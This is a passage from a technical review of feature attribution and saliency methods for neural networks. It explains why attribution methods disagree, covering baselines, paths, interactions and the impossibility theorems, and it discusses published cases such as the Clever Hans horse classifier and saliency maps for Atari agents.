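Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between methods to five choices: the reference (or baseline), the path, the perturbation distribution, the value function and the conservation rule. Each method depends on only some of them. The product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where the score is 1, shows the effect of the first three.

With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature already has its final value, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1. Sarpong and Commey use this example to show that two attributions can differ without either being wrong. Each attribution divides up the rise in $f$ from its own baseline.

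The path affects the attributions even if the baseline stays at (0, 0). Integrated gradients follows the straight line to the input, but we could also raise $x_1$ from 0 to 1 first and then $x_2$. Changing $x_1$ has no effect while $x_2$ is zero, so $x_1$ gets an attribution of 0 and $x_2$ gets 1. In the reverse order, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. The attributions add up to 1 on every path.

The perturbation distribution determines which masked inputs a method tries and how often. Suppose we run LIME without its penalty, using masks that keep each feature with probability $p$. Keeping $x_1$ raises the model's score by 1 when $x_2$ is also present, which is true for a fraction $p$ of the masks, and otherwise has no effect. The fitted coefficient of each feature is therefore $p$. It is close to 1, the value occlusion gives, when the masks keep almost everything, and close to 0 when they remove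 almost everything.

Shapley values depend on the value function $v(S)$, the score we assign when only the features in $S$ are known. An interventional value function fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones, while a conditional value function averages the model's output over inputs consistent with the known features. Suppose the model $f = x_1$ ignores $x_2$, but $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data and both average zero. At the input (1, 1), the interventional Shapley values are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The conditional Shapley values are 1/2 for each, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$.

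The conditional version thus gives half the credit to a feature that the model never uses, which seems like a good reason to reject it. But the interventional version relies on the model's score at inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data. Sarpong and Commey describe a split in the literature over which version to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost every purpose, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional ones in risk management.

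Conservation rules apply to methods that pass the score backwards through the network, such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In LRP, every layer receives the same total, and the rule sets how each neuron divides its share among its inputs. If a neuron adds contributions of +3 and −1 and must pass back a total of 2, a proportional rule passes back 3 and −1. A rule that counts only positive contributions passes back 2 and 0, so the evidence against the class disappears from the explanation.

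How much the methods disagree depends on the shape of the function the network computes, as well as on the choices behind the methods. When Neely and colleagues applied the same methods to two networks, the average correlation between methods was 0.43 for a recurrent network and 0.11 for DistilBERT. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. Neely and colleagues' result suggests that this goes too far, but it is still a useful warning against treating every disagreement as a fault in the network.

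### Eight methods as local approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes eight methods in one framework: the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, occlusion, KernelSHAP, LIME and a variant called C-LIME. All eight approximate the model around the input with a simpler function. They differ in the neighbourhood, meaning the set of inputs over which this function should match the model, and in the loss function, which measures how badly the approximation fits.

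It may not be obvious that SmoothGrad fits anything. But suppose we want a single list of slopes $w$ to represent the gradient $g$ at all the noisy copies of an input, and we penalise squared errors:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,\big\| g(x+\varepsilon) - w \big\|^2$$

The average gradient over the noisy copies minimises the squared error, so it is the best $w$, and it is also what SmoothGrad computes. If we shrink the noise to zero, we get the plain gradient. If we replace the noisy copies with points spread evenly along the line from the baseline to the input, we get the average slopes that integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$. LIME and KernelSHAP fit scores instead of slopes, and they use neighbourhoods of inputs with whole features missing.

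The paper also proves that no method can be the best approximation in every neighbourhood, a result it calls a no free lunch theorem. In the phone bill example, no single slope for usage can give both the price of another call and the cost of the whole month's usage. The paper recommends choosing the method that is most faithful to the model. To apply this advice, we first have to decide which changes to the input we care about.

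### When the methods must agree

For a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$, four methods give exactly the same attribution if they use the same baseline. Occlusion, integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME without its penalty all give

$$w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

Gradient times input gives $w_ix_i$, so it joins them when the baseline is zero.

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad give $w_i$, so they can rank the features differently even here. Suppose a credit score adds 0.01 points for each euro of monthly income and 5 points for each year in the same job. An applicant who earns 3,000 euros a month and has been in the job for two years gets 30 points for income and 10 for employment. The gradient is 0.01 for income and 5 for employment, which reverses the order. If the bank records income in thousands of euros, the gradient for income becomes 10 and the order flips again, while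 the contributions stay at 30 and 10.

The four methods also agree on curved functions if each feature acts separately. If $f(x) = h_1(x_1) + \dots + h_n(x_n)$, they all give feature $i$ the score $h_i(x_i) - h_i(x'_i)$. The phone bill has this form, which is why integrated gradients and most of the perturbation tests gave usage the same score. Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all gave different answers for the smaller of two numbers, which does not have this form.

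Another exact match occurs in networks of ReLU units without biases. A ReLU unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, and a bias is a constant added to a unit's input. If we scale an input up from zero in such a network, no unit switches on or off, so the gradient stays the same along the whole line and integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input. Koenen and Wright cite a proof by Ancona and colleagues that one version of DeepLIFT also gives this result in these networks. Most trained networks have biases, so in practice the match is usually only approximate.

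### Interactions and dependent features

If separate effects make several methods agree, effects that depend on combinations of features should drive them apart. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, make this precise for tests that remove features. An interaction is the part of the score that appears only when all the features in a set $S$ are present:

$$\Delta(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L)$$

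For the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) with baseline zero, the interaction is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, and changing only one feature from its baseline value to 1 has no effect on the output.

Methods differ in how much of each interaction they credit to a feature. The pure effect is the rise in the score when a feature is added to an empty input, and it includes no interactions. The full effect is the drop in the score when the feature is removed from the complete input, as in occlusion, and it includes every interaction in full. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its $|S|$ features. For the product, the pure effect gives each feature 0, the full effect gives 1, and the Shapley value gives 1/2. Herbinger and colleagues prove that if two such methods fill in missing features in the same way, the difference between their scores is a weighted sum of interactions, so the scores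 are equal when there are no interactions.

The other source of disagreement in their account is dependence between features, which separates the interventional value function from the conditional one. Their example contains both sources:

$$f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$$

$X_1$ is normally distributed around zero, and $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. $X_4$ is normally distributed around the value of $X_3$, so each of these two features carries information about the other. Herbinger and colleagues then split the data into regions. From their definitions, we can calculate the scores for an input in which all four features equal 1, first with all the data as the reference and then with only the region where $X_2 = X_3 = 1$:

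| Score | All data | Region with $X_2 = X_3 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, pure effect | 0 | 3 |
| $X_1$, full effect | 3 | 3 |
| $X_4$, interventional pure effect | 2 | 0 |
| $X_4$, conditional pure effect | 2.76 | 0 |

The pure effect of $X_1$ is zero over all the data because its positive effect when $X_2 = 1$ cancels its negative effect when $X_2 = -1$. Inside the region, $X_2$ is constant, so nothing cancels. The conditional effect of $X_4$ is 0.76 higher than the interventional one because $X_3$ is more likely to be 1 when $X_4 = 1$. Inside the region, $X_3$ is already known, so $X_4$ provides no further information about it.

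Both scores for $X_4$ fall to zero because $X_4$ averages 1 in the region, the same as its value in the input. The methods now agree, but they compare the input with similar inputs instead of all inputs. We therefore can't use the split to decide whether 2 or 2.76 was the better answer to the original question.

GRANITE searches for useful regions automatically. It splits the data on one feature at a time, as a decision tree does, and picks the splits that most reduce the disagreement. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on hourly bike rentals from 2011 and 2012 with three types of model: boosted trees, a random forest and a neural network. They found the regions on training data and measured the remaining disagreement on test data, as a share of the disagreement without any split:

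| Effects compared for single predictions | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full and pure | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Conditional and interventional | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |

Much of the disagreement between full and pure effects came from the hour of the day. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so a curve averaged over all days describes neither kind of day well. Splitting the data into working and non-working days removes this problem.

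Such large reductions from a few simple splits support the view that interactions and dependence caused most of the disagreement in this dataset. But Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smoothly varying effects may require many regions, which would make the result hard to read. Their claim that disagreement arises only from these two sources is partly true by definition, because they count only differences in how methods treat interactions and missing features. The framework doesn't cover the gradient at a single point, so it explains conflicts among perturbation tests better than conflicts between saliency maps and perturbation tests.

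### Baselines that only look neutral

Even a single method can give different results with different baselines. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, tested whether neutral baselines, those with a score near zero, are interchangeable. They ran RISE on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and replaced the hidden parts of ImageNet photographs with black, grey, white, a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, or the uniform colour that the network's preprocessing turns into zeros.

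RISE's maps differed noticeably between baselines. In a photograph of several people, one baseline led RISE to highlight more of them than another did. In a photograph of a bird, changing the baseline moved the highlight from the left wing to the feet. This can happen even when the network gives the baseline alone a near-zero score, because RISE shows the network only mixtures of baseline and photograph. In those mixtures, a black patch can create edges and shapes that a blurred patch does not.

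The same problem affects tests that compare saliency maps. One test replaces the pixels of an image with the baseline, starting with those a map ranks highest, and gives a higher score to maps that make the class probability fall faster. For a photograph of a flamingo, switching between the blurred and the uniform baseline changed which map scored higher, RISE's or Grad-CAM's.

Brunke and colleagues conclude that current perturbation methods should not be used in practice. Their evidence is too limited for such a broad conclusion, since they illustrate the effect of baselines with a few photographs and one network, and don't report how often the maps change substantially. But their examples do show that a baseline with a low score isn't necessarily neutral. Gradient methods that use a baseline have the same weakness. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which integrated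 gradients with a zero baseline and with a mean baseline could disagree on the sign of most features.

### Simulations with known effects

In photographs, we don't know the correct attribution. In 2024, Koenen and Wright avoided this problem by generating data from formulas and training neural networks on it. In their introductory example, the outcome is

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise}$$

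where $X_2$ averages 2. For a case with $x_2 = 2$, a network that has learned the formula perfectly gives $X_2$ a gradient of 1. Gradient times input gives it 2, and so does integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients with the mean as its baseline gives it 0. A feature can therefore have one of the highest scores under one baseline and no relevance under another.

Differences in baseline explain why the methods agreed much better across defendants than within a single prediction when Koenen and Wright analysed the COMPAS data. If features act separately, changing the baseline shifts a feature's score by the same amount in every prediction, so the correlation across predictions stays the same. But the size of the shift varies between features, so their ranking within each prediction can change.

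In their main simulations, Koenen and Wright generated 12 features with linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous effects, and repeated each setting 200 times. For each feature, they correlated the attributions with the true contributions across 1,000 test cases. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with mean baselines correlated highly with the truth in every setting, as did methods that approximate Shapley values by averaging over many baselines. Gradient times input did well on linear effects but became less accurate and less stable on the others, especially when the data were not centred on zero.

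The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did poorly throughout, and for categorical features their correlations were sometimes negative. We should expect this from methods that measure slopes, because the slope of a linear effect is the same in every case and so cannot track a contribution that varies with the feature's value.

Another simulation tested whether the methods could distinguish 10 features that affected the outcome from 10 that did not. The gradient separated them almost perfectly for linear effects and categorical features. Methods that use the mean as their only baseline had significant weaknesses because they give an important feature a score near zero whenever its value is close to average, which lowers its rank for that case. The best method therefore depends on whether we want to know how much a feature contributed to one prediction or whether the network uses the feature at all.

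Koenen and Wright conclude that methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines. Their results support this for the networks they simulated, but the study's design favours that conclusion. Its measure, a correlation across predictions, ignores constant shifts, and the simulated data had no interactions or correlated features, the two causes of disagreement that Herbinger and colleagues identify. The study also takes the true effects from the formula that generated the data, so if a network fails to learn a weak effect, an attribution that is faithful to the network will look wrong. Baselines are clearly a major cause of disagreement, but these simulations can't show whether they are the main cause in real networks.

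### Random masks and noisy estimates

Brunke and colleagues also measured how much RISE maps vary when only the random masks change. They ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 32,768 new masks per run. The original RISE experiments used 8,000 masks for the same type of network. The three maps met the cut-off for similarity for only 389 photographs. Brunke and colleagues set this cut-off at the most common distance between maps and checked it by eye. The count depends on that choice, so it doesn't mean that the other 611 photographs had useless maps.

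A photograph of several goldfish suggests why some maps never converge. If each mask hides about half of the image, at least one fish is almost always visible, so the network keeps recognising goldfish. The score then barely depends on which parts are hidden, and random variation outweighs the small differences. When Brunke and colleagues kept only a tenth of the image visible, the maps converged. But this also changes the perturbation distribution, so the stable map measures something slightly different from the unstable one.

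More samples reduce the noise, though slowly. Sarpong and Commey note that the variance of Shapley estimates from random feature orders is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. Researchers were still studying differences between repeated runs in 2026 (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*). But noise does not explain the low correlations that Krishna and colleagues found, because they ran the sampling methods until the attributions settled.

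### What the impossibility theorem proves

Choosing the settings carefully and removing the noise still doesn't guarantee a useful attribution. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that any complete and linear method can fail to beat random guessing when we use it to infer how a model behaves. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and the baseline score. It is linear if the attribution for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class of functions, a condition neural networks easily meet.

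We can see the basic problem with a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Compare these two models:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad h(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Both $f$ and $h$ rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But at the input, a small increase in $x$ raises $f$ and lowers $h$. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the model's output. Running the models at $x = 1.01$ shows the difference, since $f$ outputs 1.01 and $h$ outputs about 0.99. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise find that once the task is defined concretely, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods.

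The theorem shows that complete and linear methods can fail, but not that they fail on every model or task. It doesn't apply if we know that the model belongs to a very restricted class, such as linear functions. It also doesn't cover methods that lack one of the two properties, such as the plain gradient. The gradient distinguishes $f$ from $h$ because it is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $h$, but it can miss the effect of removing a feature.

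The theorem limits how much we can infer from the scores, whether or not the methods agree. Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that disagreement is mathematically unavoidable, but in the example above, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree perfectly on both models.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly concludes that, without further assumptions, an explanation of a single decision provides no definite information about a complex model. The explanation becomes informative if we also know that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for nearby inputs. For example, if we knew that the model in the one-feature example was a straight line, a score of 1 would give its slope. An auditor who receives an explanation of one decision therefore also needs, at a minimum, the developer's assurance that the model is simple or that the explanation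 is stable around that decision.

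## What can two methods show together that neither shows alone?

A saliency map and a perturbation test can complement each other in three ways. A map can point to a feature, and a perturbation test can then confirm or rule out that feature's influence. The difference between a feature's two scores can show how the output depends on it, for example that the output has levelled off. One method can also detect a feature that the other misses. Small mathematical functions illustrate all three benefits. In the published cases below, researchers mostly used perturbation tests to check what a map had already suggested, and no combination uncovered a feature that both methods would have missed separately.

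### Reading a gradient and an occlusion score together

To compare an occlusion score with the gradient, we can turn it into a slope by dividing it by the distance between the feature's value and its baseline:

$$\frac{f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } x'_i)}{x_i - x'_i}$$

Dividing the change in score by the change in the feature gives the average slope between the baseline and the input while the other features stay fixed. If the score follows a straight line between those points, the average slope equals the gradient, so a difference between the two means the line bends somewhere. Detecting the bend requires both numbers, although it shows how the network uses a feature and not which features it uses.

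There are four cases, depending on whether each score is high or low:

| Gradient | Occlusion score | Possible meaning | Example (gradient, occlusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The score changes steadily with the feature | $f = x$ at $x = 1$ (1, 1) |
| High | Low | The input is close to a threshold | Usage in the phone bill (10, 0.1) |
| Low | High | The score has saturated | $f = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$ (0, 1) |
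| Low | Low | The feature is irrelevant, or another feature can replace it | One of two smoke detectors, described below (0, 0) |

In a real network, we have to judge "high" and "low" by comparing features under the same method, because a saliency map gives slopes and a perturbation test gives changes in the network's score, which have different units.

The signs of the gradient and the occlusion score matter too. For the function $3x - 2x^2$ from the discussion of the impossibility theorem, the gradient at $x = 1$ is −1 and the occlusion score is 1, so the function's output falls whether we increase the feature or remove it.

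An investigator who relied only on occlusion would miss usage in the phone bill, and one who relied only on gradients would miss the saturated feature. Keeping every feature that scores highly on either method avoids both mistakes but also keeps the false positives from both. Researchers can measure this trade-off by planting known faults in a network and counting how many each method finds.

Each of the four readings is a hypothesis, because other causes can produce the same scores. A high gradient with a low occlusion score may come from the random fluctuations that SmoothGrad averages out rather than from a threshold. Changing the feature by several small amounts would distinguish the two. A low gradient with a high occlusion score may mean the baseline disturbed the network. We can check this by repeating the test with a different baseline. Occlusion, like integrated gradients, also gives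 zero to any feature that already equals its baseline.

### When both scores are zero

Redundant features are the hardest for these two methods to detect. Suppose an alarm reaches its full volume of 1 when either of two smoke detectors is on:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$$

The input is (1, 1), with both detectors on, and the baseline is (0, 0), with both off. The sum is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a small change in either detector has no effect and both gradients are 0. Switching off one detector leaves a sum of 1, so the alarm still sounds at full volume and both occlusion scores are also 0. But switching off both detectors silences the alarm, a change of 1.

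The gradient and single-feature occlusion therefore both score each detector at zero, although together the detectors determine the entire output. Integrated gradients does better, giving each detector a score of 0.5. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the alarm gets louder until both inputs reach 0.5 and then stays at its maximum, so each detector has a slope of 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The Shapley values are also 0.5, because they average over both orders of adding the detectors, and whichever detector is added first raises the volume by 1 while the second adds nothing.

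This makes integrated gradients and occlusion a more useful pair for detecting redundancy. The two methods give equal scores when every feature acts separately, so a feature with a clear integrated gradients score but no occlusion effect must interact with others.

Even this pair can miss a backup signal. Suppose the volume follows the stronger of two signals, $\max(x_1, x_2)$, at the input (1, 0.9). The first signal is stronger all along the line from the baseline, so integrated gradients gives the second signal a score of 0. The second signal's gradient and occlusion score are also 0. But if we remove the first signal, the second keeps the volume at 0.9. The second signal's Shapley value is 0.45, because the calculation includes the case in which it is added first.

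In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) trained agents (networks that learn from rewards) to control a simulated arm and press whichever of four coloured buttons matched a display. The agents received images and proprioception, which is information about the arm's own joints and forces. Because the buttons never moved, an agent could find them by sight or by repeating a learned arm movement. The saliency maps gave more weight to proprioception than to vision.

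Beylier and colleagues then trained new agents with buttons that shifted position, and the buttons had significantly more weight in the maps. The researchers suggest that the original agents had come to depend too heavily on one of two redundant sources of information. Because the new agents were trained differently, we can't tell from this comparison whether the original ones could have used sight as a backup. To find out, we would have to block vision, then proprioception, then both in the same agent.

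### A horse classifier that relied on a source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known example of a saliency map that led to a successful perturbation test. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's unintended cues. The researchers compared a neural network with an image classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses with high accuracy.

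They first computed maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For the neural network, the maps highlighted the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, the maps of some images highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag, a small piece of text identifying where the photograph came from. When the researchers looked through the photographs, they found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures and on hardly any others.

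They then cut the tag out of horse pictures, which significantly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely affected the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

The map highlighted the tag, and the perturbation tests confirmed that the classifier relied on it. The tests also provided two details that the map could not. Removing the tag showed how much the decision depended on it when a horse was present, and adding it showed that it could outweigh the evidence for a car. The neural network served as a control, since its stable output made it unlikely that the cutting itself had damaged the images. Because the map had already singled out the tag, the tests confirmed that finding but did not produce a new joint one.

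The same paper contains a less famous case in which people missed a problem in the maps. The researchers had inspected the neural network's maps for all 20 classes and seen nothing wrong with aeroplanes. They then used software to group these maps by similarity, and one group highlighted the borders of the images. The network required square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photographs, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

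For the horse pictures, the grouping showed that the classifier relied on horses and riders, on tags in portrait and landscape photographs, and on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. The paper's main text describes perturbation tests for the tags but not for the hurdles, so their role is less certain.

Such shortcuts remain a problem. The 2026 review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists cases in which image classifiers relied on backgrounds, medical models on hospital identifiers or scanner properties, and large language models on patterns in the prompt.

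### Testing explanations of Atari agents

The obvious reading of the horse classifier's map was correct. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) asked how often researchers check their readings of saliency maps for agents that play video games. They found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 of the 90 papers they searched. Forty of the claims explained what an agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps.

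Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, using versions of Breakout and Amidar that let them change the position of objects or the displayed score. They wanted changes that could occur in the game, because blurring or masking pixels can produce images unlike anything the agent has seen. They computed three kinds of saliency map, but only one used gradients. The other two blurred regions or masked objects, and would count as perturbation tests in this report. The study therefore mainly compares general-purpose attributions with changes designed to test a particular explanation.

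In the game Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball reaches the bricks at the back. The saliency map did highlight a tunnel. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, keeping the tunnel intact, and expected the highlight to move with it. Instead, the highlight weakened when they moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

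This is good evidence that the highlight depends on location, but the experiment measured the map, not the agent's aim. The result rules out the simple explanation that the agent treats all tunnels alike, though the agent may still aim at some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues had also used maps of Breakout as evidence that an agent learned to dig tunnels. They studied a different type of agent and map, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

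In the game Amidar, the player has to cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as prominent in the saliency maps as the player, which suggested that the agent used the score to navigate. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, held it constant or made it count down. All four changes affected the agent's reward over time, typically because the agent died early. But the maps hardly changed, and differences in saliency were only weakly correlated with differences in reward (0.04 to 0.27).

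This case comes closest to a joint finding. The map correctly showed that the score display mattered, and the changes in reward showed that its effect depended on which numbers appeared. The researchers had to compare the two to see that nearly identical maps can accompany quite different behaviour. The finding is more about the limits of the maps than about the agent's strategy, because the experiment doesn't establish how the agent used the score.

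In Amidar, nearby enemies seemed to stand out more in the saliency maps, as if the agent had learned to watch for them. Over 1,000 frames, however, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency was weak or close to zero. For one of the five enemies it was −0.275, in the expected direction and very unlikely to be due to chance. When Atrey and colleagues moved that enemy closer and farther away, the correlation shrank to −0.028. Simple statistics would have been enough to reject the explanation for most of the enemies, but for this one the intervention helped show that the correlation was misleading.

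In their 2025 paper, Beylier and colleagues responded to this criticism by combining maps with tests of behaviour. They trained Breakout agents with four learning algorithms and added up the LRP scores for each object. At the end of training, the bricks received about 60 percent of the total for agents trained with two of the algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20 percent for agents trained with the other two, A2C and PPO. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

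$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{changed}} - r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}$$

The result approached −1, an almost total loss of reward, for DQN and QR-DQN, but was about 0 for A2C and PPO. The score display and the wall above it received little weight in the maps, and changing them had no measurable effect on any agent.

The maps were therefore right about which agents would fail and which would cope. This is stronger evidence than a single successful test, and the differences between algorithms also appeared with gradients, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method. With only four algorithms, though, we can't rule out that DQN and QR-DQN share some other weakness that makes them sensitive to colour. Again, the test confirmed the maps, but recolouring the objects one by one would have exposed the same fault without them.

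### Three methods for studying a new language

In *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*, Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024) used different methods to answer different questions about one system. They trained pairs of agents to play two cooperative games. In a version of Pong, the agents had to catch two balls, and in Collectors, they had to reach targets before a countdown ended. The agents couldn't see each other but could exchange short messages made of symbols that had no meaning at the start, so any useful code had to develop during training.

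Pairs that could exchange messages did much better. In Pong, they reached a reward of more than 100, compared with about 25 for pairs without messages. But the higher reward doesn't show when the messages began to matter, at which points in a game they mattered, or what they meant.

The researchers calculated gradients at regular intervals during training to find out when messages began to matter. They counted a message as important if its saliency was close to that of the most salient input at that moment. The share of important messages rose with the reward, although the pattern was less clear for longer messages.

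To locate the important moments within a game, they used a perturbation test. They replaced each message with the alternatives and measured how much the probabilities of the agent's actions changed, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\max_t D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{original}} \,\|\, P_{\text{changed}}^{(t)}\big)$$

Here, $P$ is the set of action probabilities and $t$ identifies the replacement. The result rose sharply at some moments and stayed near zero at others, which suggests the agents relied on messages only some of the time.

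Wolff and colleagues checked this by replacing messages with noise, either when the perturbation test indicated high sensitivity or when it indicated low sensitivity. A game ends when the agents miss a ball or target, so a longer game means better play:

| Game and message length | No noise | Noise at low sensitivity | Noise at high sensitivity | Noise throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 1 symbol | 844.0 | 803.1 | 443.9 | 460.4 |
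| Collectors, 1 symbol | 231.1 | 256.4 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Collectors, 4 symbols | 99.4 | 84.9 | 83.4 | 76.2 |

For one-symbol messages, noise at the sensitive moments did about as much damage as constant noise, while noise at other moments did little. The paper's text gives different figures for Collectors (a fall from 272.7 to 38.2), but both sets of figures show a large drop. With four-symbol messages in Collectors, noise shortened the games by about the same amount at both kinds of moment, so the perturbation test didn't identify the important moments.

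To find out what the messages meant, the researchers trained small networks, called diagnostic classifiers, to predict a suspected meaning from them. With one-symbol messages in Pong, a classifier correctly identified which agent was higher on the screen 68 percent of the time. In Collectors, a classifier predicted which of up to three targets each agent would move towards with 79 percent accuracy. The messages therefore contained some of this information, though these results don't prove that the agents used it.

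The saliency values and the perturbation test each added something, but combining them revealed nothing that both would have missed alone. The perturbation test could also have tracked the messages during training, since a one-symbol message has at most three alternatives in these games, but gradients required less computation. Wolff and colleagues agree with Atrey and colleagues that saliency is mainly useful for exploration.

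### Would perturbation tests have been enough?

A gradient is the limit of the output's change relative to the input's change as the input's change shrinks to zero, so enough perturbation tests could reproduce anything a gradient shows. One could fairly object that exhaustive testing would therefore have found every feature in these cases without a saliency map.

The objection is correct in principle, but the tests would have to include changes of every size, not only the removal of features. In the phone bill example, only a small change in usage shows the price of the next unit.

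Removing every combination of features also quickly becomes impossible. If we divide an image into 49 regions, there are 49 ways to remove one region and 1,176 ways to remove two. There are about 563 trillion ways to remove any number of regions, and testing them all would take roughly 18,000 years at a thousand runs per second. Redundant features like the two smoke detectors show up only when we remove the right combination, so a method for choosing which combinations to test, such as gradients, can be valuable.

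The features in the published cases were much easier to find, so the maps saved work but were not essential. For the horse classifier, covering each of 49 regions in all 9,963 photographs would have taken about half a million runs, including one for each intact image. This was feasible in 2019 and would probably have exposed the tag. Beylier and colleagues annotated only four kinds of object in Breakout, so they could have tested each one directly.

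More computation wouldn't have solved the problem with the aeroplanes either. A person has to interpret occlusion maps too, and someone who overlooked the borders in one set of maps could easily overlook them in another.

### Where a network looks and what it uses

A saliency map shows which locations matter, but not whether the network responds to the colour, texture or shape of what is there. In Lapuschkin and colleagues' study of a Pinball agent, the maps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers, which players normally use to hit the ball. The researchers had to watch the games to discover that the agent nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling back and forth over a switch.

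Some image properties, such as average brightness, have no location. If a network's score is the average brightness of an image with 50,176 pixels, every pixel has the same gradient, about 0.00002, and the saliency map is a uniform grey. Occlusion has the same problem because it also assigns scores to locations. A perturbation test can identify the relevant property only if it changes that property and leaves the others alone, as Beylier and colleagues did when they recoloured the bricks without moving them.

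This limitation affects how well people can use maps. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 64 people looked at example images and predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in new ones. Participants who saw LRP maps of the examples were right 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for those who did not. Features that a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 84 percent of those they named when asked what the network was sensitive to, compared with 55 percent for participants without maps. They mentioned general properties such as colour and contrast less often, even though these may also affect the network.

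The broadest evidence comes from *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), which reviews 68 studies of how saliency maps affect people's performance on image tasks. Of the 47 studies that compared maps with no explanation, 55 percent found a benefit, 30 percent found that maps made performance worse and 70 percent found no effect. The figures add up to more than 100 percent because many studies reported several results. They also don't account for effect size, so we can't use them to estimate how much maps help on average.

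The results varied by task. Saliency maps helped most consistently when people were looking for faults or biases in a network, where the location of the evidence is often the main clue. They did not help people understand why a network confused two similar species of fox, because the maps looked almost the same for correct and incorrect answers. Müller also reports that professional developers sometimes stopped looking for further faults after finding one apparent problem in a few examples, which is a risk for anyone who uses maps to decide what to test.

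Adding information about what the network had detected helped more reliably. In every study in the review that made the comparison, people did better with maps and concept-based explanations, which might show other images containing the same pattern, than with maps alone. Concept-based explanations are not perturbation tests, so this result supports combining different kinds of information but not specifically saliency maps and perturbation tests. One study in the review comes closer to that combination. It arranged several maps in a tree that showed how different image regions affected the network's confidence, and participants became better at predicting which regions mattered.

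## How can gradients choose which interventions to run?

Gradients can help researchers choose interventions in two ways. For images, they can guide a search for a small region that keeps the network's score high. For components inside a language model, they can estimate the effect of every possible intervention, so researchers need to run only the most promising ones. In both cases, gradients reduce the number of runs, but researchers still rely on the interventions to measure the effect.

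### Searching for a sufficient image region

An image has far too many combinations of regions to test them all. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, searched for a good combination with gradients instead. They looked for the mask that keeps the score as high as possible while leaving only a fixed share $a$ of the image visible:

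$$m_a = \arg\max_{m\,:\,\text{area}(m)=a} f(m \otimes x)$$

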